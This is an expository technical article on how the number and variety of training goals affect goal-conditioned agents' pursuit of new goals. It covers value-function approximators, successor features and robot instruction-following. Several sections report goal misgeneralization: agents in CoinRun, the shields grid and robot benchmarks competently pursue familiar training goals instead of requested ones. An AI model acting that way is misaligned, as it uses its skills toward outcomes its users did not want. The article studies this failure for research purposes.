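# How many and how varied training goals an agent needs before it pursues new ones

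## Goals as inputs, and three ways an agent can respond to a new one

A goal-conditioned agent is a learned program that takes two inputs, its observations and a description of a goal. The description may be a coordinate, a picture, a logical formula or a sentence. For example, a robot arm that accepts a target position can push a box to any spot on a table, so nobody has to train a separate arm for each spot. Training covers only some of the possible goals, and users will ask for others. When given a new goal, the agent may achieve it, act ineffectively, or skilfully do something it learned for a different goal.

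Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r_t. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + ..., a sum of future rewards in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

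When an agent takes a goal g as an extra input, its policy becomes π(a | s, g), its value function becomes Q(s, a, g), and each goal has its own reward function r_g. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) develops this setup for a simulated robot arm. It treats a goal as a test f_g that gives 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for all others, and the agent receives −1 at every step on which the test gives 0. Each episode starts with a randomly drawn starting state and goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. In the pushing task, the goal is a point in space, and the test checks whether the box is within a small distance of it. A goal can also constrain only a small part of the state, such as an x coordinate. Changing the goal changes the reward but not the physics, so *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) classes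 learning with many goals as one case of a wider problem, in which some context stays constant through an episode and can alter rewards, physics or appearances.

An agent's training goals are the goals it receives during training. A held-out goal is one that researchers keep back for testing. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote that their method, with a powerful enough network, lets an agent learn to achieve a goal it never observed in training, though a given agent may not do so.

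### A request for the stapler

Suppose engineers train a household robot to fetch eight objects, including a mug, a sponge and a bottle. The goal input is a sentence such as "bring the mug". After training, the robot fetches all eight reliably. Someone then asks for the stapler, which is in plain view on the table but never appeared in a training request.

The robot may go to the stapler and bring it. This is *faithful pursuit*, which means behaviour aimed at the goal the agent received, whether or not it succeeds. Real robots can do something close to this. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained vision and language models that engineers fine-tune to output actions from images and instructions. After training on eight objects, the robot had to pick one of seven other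 grocery items by name, with four distractors around it. The best model kept a high success rate over 100 attempts. However, every object in those scenes was new, so no familiar object could draw the arm away.

The robot may also freeze, wave its arm about, or grip the stapler and drop it. These are *capability failures*, in which the behaviour serves no identifiable goal, or the robot aims at the right goal but lacks the skill to reach it. Dropping the stapler also counts as faithful pursuit, since that term describes the aim and not the outcome. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports a case of this sort from tests that moved a requested object away from its training position. With the ketchup at an intermediate distance, the arm reached it in every episode but never completed the task. At the three farthest positions the arm never reached the ketchup, and we can't tell from that count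 alone whether it wandered or went back to the old spot.

Finally, the robot may turn smoothly and bring the mug. This is *collapse onto a familiar goal*, in which the agent competently pursues a training goal when asked for something else. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness study of VLAs, reports a close parallel. It used a scene that training had paired with "pick up the alphabet soup", but asked for the tomato sauce, which was also there. Success fell nearly to zero, and the models still tended to go for the soup.

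If only success and failure are recorded, the frozen robot and the one with the mug both score zero, but their failures have different remedies and risks. More grasping practice may prevent another dropped stapler, but it won't help the robot with the mug. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, while one that keeps its skills but has the wrong aim can use them to bring about outcomes nobody wanted. Telling these cases apart requires formal or behavioural tests of which goal the agent pursues.

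### Four ways for a goal to be new

A new goal can lie *between training goals*. If the robot learned to put things on shelves at 50 and 150 centimetres, a shelf at 100 centimetres is new but inside the range. This is usually called interpolation, which *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as testing on values within the limits of the training set.

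A goal can be *a new combination of known parts*. For example, the robot has fetched red mugs and blue bowls, and is now asked for a blue mug. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the ability to recombine known parts and rules systematicity, a term from linguistics. Their example is an agent that stacks blocks in configurations it has never built before.

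The *pairing of start and goal* can also be new. The robot has gone from the hall to the kitchen and from the kitchen to the garage, and now has to go from the hall to the garage. It knows both places but has no experience of that trip.

Finally, *new kinds of goal* fall outside the range of the training goals or vary in a way that those goals never did. An example is "keep the mug away from the cat", given to a robot that has only fetched things. One request can combine several kinds of novelty, for instance by falling inside the training range in one dimension and outside it in another. The same request can also be new in different ways for different agents. "Stapler" is a new kind of goal for a robot that learned eight arbitrary sounds for eight objects, because nothing connects the new sound to the object. A VLA may have been pretrained on both the word and pictures of staplers, in which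 case it only has to combine them with a grasp it has already learned.

Any of these tests can be zero-shot or not. Zero-shot testing, as Kirk and colleagues define it, forbids both further training in the test situations and any data from them. If the agent gets ten demonstrations with the stapler, or a round of fine-tuning, success shows that it can learn the new goal quickly, but not what it would have done when first asked. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, is enough to make it do the task well. By that definition, a robot that brings the mug, and brings the stapler after slight tuning, already had the skill before the tuning.

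### The coin and the shields

Shah and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. Collapse onto a familiar goal is one form of it. The best-known demonstrations use agents that receive no goal as input and whose goal is specified only by the reward, so they isolate the effect of the training situations.

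Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. At test time, the experimenters placed it at random accessible locations, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as well as before. The reward had never favoured the end of the level itself, but reaching the coin had meant reaching the end on every training level.

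The agent had trained on 100,000 levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they drew on almost a hundred million, and their agent also ran past the coin, so a shortage of levels is not a good explanation. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions and found that an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Varying the coin's position increases the *task diversity* of the training levels, meaning how well they cover the ways new tasks can differ, without increasing their number.

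An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, so both teams compared their results with runs in which the coin was invisible. Shah and colleagues found nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the agent ignored it. But Langosco and colleagues found that even the agent with the least varied training missed the coin somewhat less often than expected from the invisible-coin baseline.

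The 2% threshold does not carry over to other environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) noted that nobody had tried a smaller share in CoinRun, so they built three new gridworlds to look for the threshold. In one, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner unless at least about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a version of the mouse task with cheese on a dish.

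Training can fail to teach the true goal if only a small share of levels distinguish it from its stand-in (the corner). Let α be the share of training levels on which the two goals require different behaviour, and suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the stand-in loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best possible score. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore end with the wrong policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on the learning algorithm.

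The shields experiment of Shah and colleagues varies episode length. An agent moves on a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gets +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it collides while carrying a shield, it avoids the penalty, and the monster and the shield both vanish. Shields themselves earn no reward. The best policy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

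The experimenters trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while monsters are present" earn nearly the same reward there. After the monsters had gone, the 25-step agent still collected shields instead of apples, though not at every opportunity. The 100-step agent had seen boards without monsters, and it behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent. All the agents trained for at least three billion steps. The 25-step agent lacked experience of boards without monsters, and more 25-step episodes would have supplied very little of it.

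### Why a goal input does not settle the matter

A single policy needs a goal input to respond differently to two requests in the same scene. The input makes the right policy possible, but training may still produce a different one, so telling these agents what to get would not necessarily have fixed them.

Training scores a policy by its average return over the training goals. If two policies choose the same actions for every training goal, they get the same score, even if they act differently for other goals. Suppose the fetching robot works in a room with ten objects and has learned eight of the names. Each of the two remaining names could send it to any of the ten objects, so 100 assignments fit the training perfectly, and only one is right. Another million episodes with the same eight names would not eliminate any of them, but teaching the robot a ninth name would leave only ten. A held-out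 goal is the α = 0 case of the corner-and-cheese argument, where even perfect optimization does not favor the right policy.

This is weaker than it may look, because learning does not choose among the 100 assignments at random. A network that uses a single mechanism to match names to objects gets new names right without further training, whereas a lookup table does not. Such a mechanism may well be easier to learn than a table when there are many names. Shah and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and to chance, such as the network's random initial settings. The useful disagreement is about what those biases are and under which training conditions they favour the right rule.

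An agent's preferences between objects are not easy to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. They report that it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, and in their experiments shape generally counted for more than colour. Their agents were still consistent. The experimenters gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs, though the training objective did not constrain those choices. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so an agent that pursues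 a familiar goal may be pursuing one from an earlier stage.

Those agents had no goal input either. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, used a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the choice among them was often inexplicable. In current robot models the input sometimes has no effect, because the training data made it unnecessary. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that a robot model performed nearly the same grasp when the instruction was a string of random letters. In other cases the instruction does affect the behaviour, but the result is still wrong. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes altered instructions that led a robot model to reproduce another behaviour from its training demonstrations instead of doing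 what was requested. When the model picked the wrong object and the experimenters moved that object, the arm followed it to its new place.

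## One value function for many goals

The simplest way to handle many goals is to learn a separate value function for each. An older system called the Horde does this, with a fixed set of value functions that all learn from one stream of experience. A Horde built for eight objects has no value function for a ninth. A universal value function approximator (UVFA) replaces the set with one learned function, V(s, g; θ), which takes a state s and a goal g and estimates the future reward, where θ is the network's adjustable numbers. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), reasoning that goals resemble one another just as states do. If two goals are neighbouring squares on a map, the values for one are a good guide to the values for the other.

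In most of the experiments, the goals were states. The agent gets a reward of 1 on entering the goal state and 0 otherwise, and nothing after arrival counts, so the value of a goal falls as the number of steps to it grows. A second version, Q(s, a, g; θ), scores actions, and the agent chooses a high-scoring action for its current goal.

### Architectures and training

The *concatenated* architecture joins the state and the goal into one input and passes it through a single network. The *two-stream* architecture has one network that turns the state into a list of n numbers, φ(s), and another that turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). A simple operation, usually the dot product φ_1ψ_1 + ... + φ_nψ_n, then combines the lists. When goals are states, the two networks can share their first layers, so that what the agent learns about being in a state also helps it represent that state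 as a goal.

With two streams, training can proceed in stages. Experimenters who know the correct values for some pairs of state and goal first put them in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then factorize the table by finding a short list of numbers for each row and column, such that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list reproduces the entry where they meet. This step ignores what the states and goals look like. Afterwards, one network learns to turn each state's description into its row's list, and the other learns to turn each goal's description into its column's list. In a gridworld with two rooms of 7 by 7 squares, Schaul and colleagues found that training in stages was about ten times faster than training the whole system at once.

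A reinforcement learner has no table of correct values. It can train a small Horde and use its estimates as the table, or it can bootstrap, moving each estimate towards a later one. To bootstrap, the learner picks a stored step (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) and a random goal g, and moves Q(s_t, a_t, g) towards r_g + γ_g max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a, g), where γ_g is the usual discount but 0 at the goal. Any stored step can be used for any goal, because the environment's dynamics don't depend on the goal. However, bootstrapping while generalizing over goals is often unstable. To counter this, Schaul and colleagues replaced the dot product with γ raised to the distance between φ and ψ, which keeps the estimates between 0 and 1, like the true values.

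### A table of rank two

The rank of a table is the smallest number r for which every entry is the dot product of r numbers assigned to its row and r numbers assigned to its column.

Suppose a corridor has four squares. A door beside square 1 opens into a long, narrow west room, and a door beside square 4 opens into a similar east room. The first two squares of the west room are W1 and W2, and those of the east room are E1 and E2. The discount factor γ is 1/2, so a goal n steps away has value (1/2)^(n−1).

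| Start | W1 | W2 | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Square 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Square 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Square 4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/2 |

This table has rank two, so two numbers are enough to describe each square: its closeness to the west door and its closeness to the east door. The squares are (1, 1/8), (1/2, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2) and (1/8, 1), and the goals are W1 = (1, 0), W2 = (1/2, 0), E1 = (0, 1) and E2 = (0, 1/2). Making the rooms deeper adds columns without raising the rank.

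If the training goals are W1 and E1, their columns contain everything about the corridor that any goal in either room requires. In general, r goals determine the state features, up to a change of coordinates that leaves every value the same, if none of their columns is a combination of the others. Twenty training goals in the west room would do worse than these two, because all twenty columns are multiples of one another and none of them involves the east door.

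To reach E2, the agent needs both good state features and a goal network, or encoder, that turns the description of E2 into the right pair of numbers. If the network outputs (0, 1/2), the values are exact. With (0, 1), the values are double what they should be, but every move is still correct. With (1, 0), the agent walks efficiently to W1, which is collapse onto a familiar goal. With (0, 0), all squares score the same, so the agent has no basis for choosing a move. With (1/2, 1/2), the agent goes west from squares 1 and 2 and east from squares 3 and 4.

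The encoder has been trained on only two examples, W1 and E1. If the right encoder is linear in m descriptive numbers, and the designers build in that linearity, then m independent descriptions determine it. A flexible network's output for E2 depends on its inductive biases, as the fetching robot's response to an untrained name did. The training goals must therefore vary enough in their values to determine the state features, and enough in their descriptions to teach the encoder how to handle new descriptions. A set of goals can easily meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

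### Tests on pairs and goals left out of training

Schaul and colleagues measured the error in the predicted values and scored the agent's behaviour on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (optimal). In a gridworld with four rooms, behaviour became optimal at a low rank, while the value estimates kept improving as the rank rose. Inaccurate values can still produce optimal behaviour. In the corridor, for example, doubling every value for E2 changes none of the moves.

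Some of the tests removed entries from the table at random, and behaviour worsened only gradually as more were removed. A bootstrapped UVFA in a world with two rooms of 10 by 10 squares also generalized well, though not perfectly, provided it trained on about a quarter of all pairs of state and goal. Random removal leaves nearly every goal with some entries, so these tests cover new pairings of starts and goals, which raise the separate problem of joining known routes. Two known values of E2, such as those from squares 1 and 4, would be enough to solve for its pair of numbers. A held-out goal has an empty column, so its pair of numbers has to come from its description alone.

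Four other experiments did hold out whole goals. "Lava World" is a gridworld with deadly squares.

| Setting | Training goals | Held-out goals | Result on held-out goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava World, one room | A random half of all states | The other half | Useful quality of behaviour |
| Four rooms | States in three rooms | States in the fourth room | Quality of 24%, give or take 8 points |
| Lava World, three rooms | 12 | 25 | Squared value error of 0.4, against 0.6 on the training goals |
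| Ms. Pac-Man | 29 pellets | 5 pellets examined | Values resembled those learned directly |

In the one-room test, a random half of the states covers every part of the room, so the encoder mostly has to interpolate. The fourth room is harder because the encoder had never received a goal from there, although the agent had met its squares as states and shared layers could carry that knowledge over to the goal side. The agent did better than random but was far from optimal. We can't tell from its quality score of 24% whether, when it failed, it wandered or walked competently to a goal in another room.

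The Ms. Pac-Man test used real screen images, with the pellet's coordinates as the goal. The comparison values came from a larger Horde of 150 value functions. Schaul and colleagues reported "decent" behaviour from preliminary experiments but gave no numbers. In the three-room Lava World, they also continued training on the held-out goals. Good performance then took about 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 from scratch, so the agent had already learned much of what the new goals required in the first round of training.

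*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) extended the method to agents that choose among skills, which are small policies with their own stopping rules. One value function, Q(s, g, o), scores the skill o, and another, Q(s, g, o, a), scores actions within it, so the tables have three and four dimensions, each with its own stream. The experiment used 25 goals spread over three of four rooms, and 50 numbers per stream were enough to reproduce the table. On three goals in the fourth room, over ten episodes each, Arora reports near-optimal route lengths and better results than an ordinary UVFA in the same hierarchical setting. This looks much better than 24%, but the measures differ and three goals is a very small sample. Episodes also started in all four rooms, so the held-out room was again unfamiliar only as a destination.

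### Relabelling failures with the goals they reached

A UVFA needs experience of reaching goals, but an untrained agent seldom reaches the goal it is given. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a target string, and the reward is −1 until the two strings match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so the agent might never receive any reward but −1.

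Their remedy, hindsight experience replay, changes the goal after the fact. When an episode aimed at a goal g ends in state s_T, the learner stores each step twice, once with g and once with a goal that s_T satisfies, and recalculates the rewards for the second copy. A failed attempt at g can then also serve as a successful attempt at the second goal. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Without relabelling, a standard value-learning network solved the bit-flipping task only up to 13 bits, while with relabelling it easily solved 50. At 50 bits there are about 10^15 possible targets, so a randomly drawn test target will almost always be new, but the same rule of flipping the bits that differ works for all of them.

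Relabelling adds goals that the agent reached by accident, starting with those that random behaviour can reach and moving to harder ones as the agent improves. It cannot add an outcome the agent never produces. In the pick-and-place task, where the target is in the air, Andrychowicz and colleagues could at first train a policy only by starting half the training episodes from a single recorded state in which the arm already held the box. They later found this unnecessary if some targets lay on the table and others in the air.

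The method also needs a rule that maps any state to a goal it satisfies. For pushing a box, the rule reads off the box's position. If goals are sentences, a person or program has to supply a sentence that fits the outcome, and relabelling produces only the kinds of description that this person or program uses. An experimenter may keep a position out of the list of requested goals, but if the box lands there during training, relabelling turns that position into a training goal. A test of held-out goals therefore has to check that they are absent from the relabelled goals too.

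### Goals as weights on features

In a UVFA, the network has to learn the similarities between goals. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) instead assumes a particular form for the reward. Let c(s, a, s′) be a list of d features of a step, such as whether the agent picked up an object or knocked into something. A goal is a list w of d weights, one for each feature, and the reward is the dot product c · w.

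For a fixed policy π, let C^π(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s and then following π. These totals are the policy's *successor features*. Since w stays the same at every step, it comes out of the sum:

Q^π_w(s, a) = E[c_1 · w + γ c_2 · w + γ² c_3 · w + ...] = C^π(s, a) · w

An agent that has learned C^π can therefore evaluate the policy π on any new goal with one dot product. In principle, the linear form can represent any reward, because the reward itself can be one of the features. But the agent can evaluate π on a held-out goal this way only if the designers or the learner included suitable features in advance.

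*Generalized policy improvement* uses these evaluations to choose actions. Suppose the agent has learned policies π_1 to π_n for n training goals. When it receives a new w, it computes the value of every action under each old policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every old policy from every state. It can be better than all of them because the agent can rely on different policies' values in different states.

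They also bound the loss on the new goal. Let w_j be the weights of the training goals, c_max the greatest length of the expected feature vector over states and actions, and ε the largest error in the value estimates. If the old policies are optimal for their own goals, then

Q*_w(s, a) − Q^π_w(s, a) ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × (c_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here Q*_w is the best achievable value, π is the agent's combined policy, and min_j ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance to the nearest training goal.

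If two goals never differ by more than δ in the expected reward for a step, switching between them changes any policy's return by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + ..., which is δ/(1 − γ). The best policy for the new goal therefore loses at most that amount when it is scored on the nearest training goal, where the old policy scores at least as well. The old policy loses at most the same amount again when it is scored on the new goal, so its total shortfall there is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The combined policy does no worse. δ itself is at most c_max times the distance between the goals' weights. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) defines the same δ, the largest reward difference between two tasks, for its version of the theory.

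For example, suppose c_max is 1, w has length 1 and γ is 0.9. Returns then lie between −10 and 10. If the estimates are exact, a training goal at a distance of 0.1 guarantees a loss of at most 2. At a distance of 1, the bound is 20, which is uninformative because no two returns can differ by more than that.

Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent can obtain a guarantee for every goal by covering the space of goals with balls around its training goals. The number of balls needed grows quickly with d. Halving the radius takes roughly 2^d times as many, or about a thousand times as many for ten features. The corridor needed only two suitable goals for its state features, so why should linear rewards need so many?

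### Why optimal values bend

A fixed policy π has value C^π · w, which is linear in the reward weights w, but the best policy changes with w. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) observe in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that the weights in a universal value function both set the reward and select the policy. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is generally not linear in w.

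The optimal value may not be linear in the goal, even for an agent that makes only one choice. At a fork in a path, going left yields one apple, going right yields one pear, and either choice ends the episode. The goal w = (w_1, w_2) gives the worth of an apple and a pear, so the optimal value is the larger of w_1 and w_2. This is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Linear interpolation would also predict 1 for the halfway goal (1/2, 1/2), but the true value is 1/2. For (−1, 0), where apples are harmful, linear extrapolation gives −1, but the true value is 0 because the agent can go right.

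The optimal value has a flat piece for each policy that is best somewhere, with a bend where the best policy changes. Within one piece, a single training goal is enough for optimal behaviour, even if the new goal is far away. The distance bound doesn't account for this, so it is too pessimistic there. Across a bend, the agent may need a skill it has never learned. For example, the fork could have a third path leading to a second junction, with 0.8 of an apple and 0.8 of a pear one step beyond it. With γ = 0.95, an agent trained only for apples would turn back at the second junction to fetch the whole apple, and an agent trained only for pears would turn back for the whole pear. For the goal (1/2, 1/2), both old policies therefore give the third path a value of about 0.45, below the 0.5 for going left or right. The combined policy goes left or right for 0.5, although the third path is worth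 0.76.

When this agent fetches an apple, as it did in training, it has evaluated its old behaviours by the new goal and chosen the best of them. By the definitions used here, it is pursuing the new goal faithfully but has too few behaviours to choose from. An observer who saw only the fetching might call it collapse onto a familiar goal.

A two-stream UVFA also has to represent the bends in value where the best policy changes. Its values are linear in ψ(g), but ψ can be any function of the goal's description, so the encoder has to learn where those bends are. Borsa and colleagues note that using a neural network in effect assumes that values vary smoothly as the goal changes. Successor features with generalized policy improvement don't depend on this smoothness, and work even if the agent stores them in a plain table, but they also don't take advantage of smoothness where it exists.

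The robot-arm experiment by Barreto and colleagues shows that agents can improve on new goals even when the bound guarantees nothing. A simulated two-jointed arm had 12 target positions, and the agents trained on only four. Training on any one of these also improved performance on the others, including the eight held-out targets. The features were the negated distances to all 12 targets, and each goal was a list with a single 1 and eleven 0s. Any two such lists are √2 apart, which is more than the length of either list, 1, so the bound gave no guarantee for the held-out targets. The agents had no policies for those eight targets, but their designers had given them a way to evaluate the new goals by including the distance to each target in the features.

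### Combining the two approaches

*Universal Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Ashley and colleagues, 2020) makes successor features a function of the goal, because on their own they "cannot directly generalize to new goals". It reports faster training and effective transfer in a gridworld and two physics simulations. Borsa and colleagues had already taken a similar approach. Their network outputs C(s, a, z), the successor features of the best policy for the goal z, and the agent scores actions by C(s, a, z) · w. The policy now depends on z, and w is used only to score actions, whereas previously w served both purposes.

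The agent can compare policies for any set of goals z. If the set contains only the new goal, the agent behaves as a UVFA. If it contains the training goals, the agent performs generalized policy improvement. The set can also include both. The corresponding bound has one term for the distance from the new goal to the nearest z in the set, and another for the largest error in the network's successor features over the set. Adding the new goal reduces the distance to zero. But the network never trained on that z, so its error there may be large, and an overestimate can cause the agent to pass over an old policy that would have worked well.

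Forward-backward representations remove the need for hand-chosen features. One network outputs a forward vector F(s, a, z) and another outputs a backward vector B(s′). Their dot product estimates how much discounted time the agent will spend in s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy indexed by z, which always picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Given a new reward function, the agent computes z by averaging reward times B(s′) over stored states. If these estimates are exact, F(s, a, z) · z is the value of the policy for that reward, and the policy is optimal. Training needs no rewards or list of goals. Breadth depends instead on the stored experience, which has to cover the relevant states, and on the length of the vectors, which limits the rewards they can distinguish.

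Recent work still builds on universal successor features. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) presents the UVFA as the special case z = w and says the general form can solve new tasks zero-shot. However, studies differ in what they count as new. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025), which compares learning in humans and machines, assumes that the algorithm knows all accessible goals and their weights, including the test goals. Experience gathered for one goal can then train the successor features for all of them, so a test goal shapes the agent's learning even if the agent has never been asked to pursue it.

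### Reaching along a line with 25, 13, 7 and 4 goals

In a simple enough task, researchers can count how many training goals an agent needs. In *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022) simulated a mobile robot in a unit square. It started near the bottom edge, went round an obstacle on the left or the right, and stopped at a goal on a horizontal line near the top. The goal input was the goal's horizontal coordinate, between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot learned from example trajectories rather than rewards and used a recurrent network to predict and plan its movements, so it was a goal-conditioned agent but not a UVFA.

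The experimenters prepared four training sets, with 25, 13, 7 and 4 goals, and trained five networks on each. They then tested every network on ten untrained goals drawn at random from the same interval, measuring the distance between the robot's final position and the goal. Accuracy on new goals became stable with seven or more training trajectories, but the experimenters did not test five or six. If the training goals were evenly spaced from one end of the interval to the other, they were 0.1 apart in the set of seven and 0.2 apart in the set of four.

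This is about as favourable a case as one could devise. The goals differ in only one dimension, which is also the input, and the test goals lie within the trained range. The only sharp change is in which side of the obstacle to pass. Matsumoto and colleagues also taught a robot to circle the obstacle, but they gave it demonstrations in both directions and did not test whether it could work out how to circle from having learned to reach.

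A different network might have needed a different number of training goals. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues (2022), in *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, compared architectures on identical training goals. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards or backwards at a requested speed. They randomly assigned 85% of the 40 speeds (34) to training and the other 6 to testing. The baseline was a UVFA-style network that received the state and the requested speed together. The alternative was a hypernetwork, which took the speed and output the weights of a second network. This second network was a complete policy for that speed and took only the state as input. Both architectures learned from the same near-optimal solutions to the training tasks, with the same losses. The hypernetwork did significantly better on the held-out speeds, and also in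 tests with a simulated walker and a simulated finger that spins an object.

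## When training data let an agent ignore or misuse its goal input

At the start of each run, the simulated cheetah's state didn't reveal the requested speed, so a policy needed the goal input to do well. But people often collect robot demonstrations by repeating one task many times in one scene, so a picture of the scene is enough to identify the task. A policy trained on such data can ignore its instructions without doing worse on it. Adding more goals doesn't help if each new goal comes with its own scene.

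### How much a scene reveals about the goal

The conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) measures how much uncertainty remains about the instruction ℓ after seeing the scene v. For a single scene whose instructions occur in proportions p(ℓ | v), this uncertainty is −Σ p(ℓ | v) log₂ p(ℓ | v) bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(ℓ | v) is the average of this value over all the scenes in the data.

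Two training sets can each have ten goals but differ in whether they reward the agent for reading its instruction. If each task has its own scene, the scene determines the goal, so H(ℓ | v) is zero and a policy that ignores the instruction can still be perfect. If all ten tasks occur equally often in a single scene, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and such a policy will choose the right task only one time in ten.

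The proportions of the tasks also matter. If one of the ten tasks in the shared scene makes up 91% of the demonstrations and the other nine make up 1% each, the uncertainty falls to about 0.7 bits, and a policy that always does the common task is right 91% of the time.

The same quantity, H(ℓ | v), limits how much a policy can gain in training by reading its instructions. In imitation learning, a policy learns to give high probability to the demonstrated actions, and its loss is the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ). Reading the instruction can lower the best possible loss by I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ), the information that the action and instruction share given the scene. This equals H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a), so it can't exceed H(ℓ | v). *APT* (2026) uses this to show that if H(ℓ | v) is at most ε, the best policy that sees only the scene has a loss within ε of that of the best policy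 that also reads the instruction. The corner-and-cheese argument had the same form, but used the share of distinguishing levels instead of the entropy.

*APT* adds that training favours the scene-only solution because it is simpler. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that pretrained models differed substantially in how prone they were to this shortcut on the same dataset, so simplicity can't be the only reason models learn it, and low entropy doesn't make it inevitable even though it makes it possible.

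The instructions also have to require different actions, so high entropy alone isn't enough. If half the requests in a scene are "bring the mug" and half are "fetch the mug", the entropy H(ℓ | v) is one bit, but I(a; ℓ | v) is zero because the action is the same.

### Robots trained without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a vision-language-action model could do without instructions by training one version normally and another on images alone. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the image-only version succeeded 44.6% of the time and the normal version 47.8%. Some individual tasks showed much larger differences, in both directions. Moving an object from a plate to a bowl worked in 26% of trials without instructions and 60% with them, but putting a bottle in a cabinet worked in 70% without and 46% with.

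The experiment on LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, is nearly a real case of the example in bits. In three suites each scene has one task, while in the Goal suite all ten tasks share a scene.

| LIBERO suite | Tasks per scene | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 1 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 1 | 92.0% | 86.0% |
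| Goal | 10 | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Choosing among ten tasks at random would succeed about 10% of the time.

More varied data may not remove the problem. On two large sets of real robot demonstrations, the image-only version reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the normal version. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although 0.13 is over 60% higher. In a simulated test environment that looked different from the training scenes, the image-only version almost never succeeded, while the normal version averaged a 55.2% success rate.

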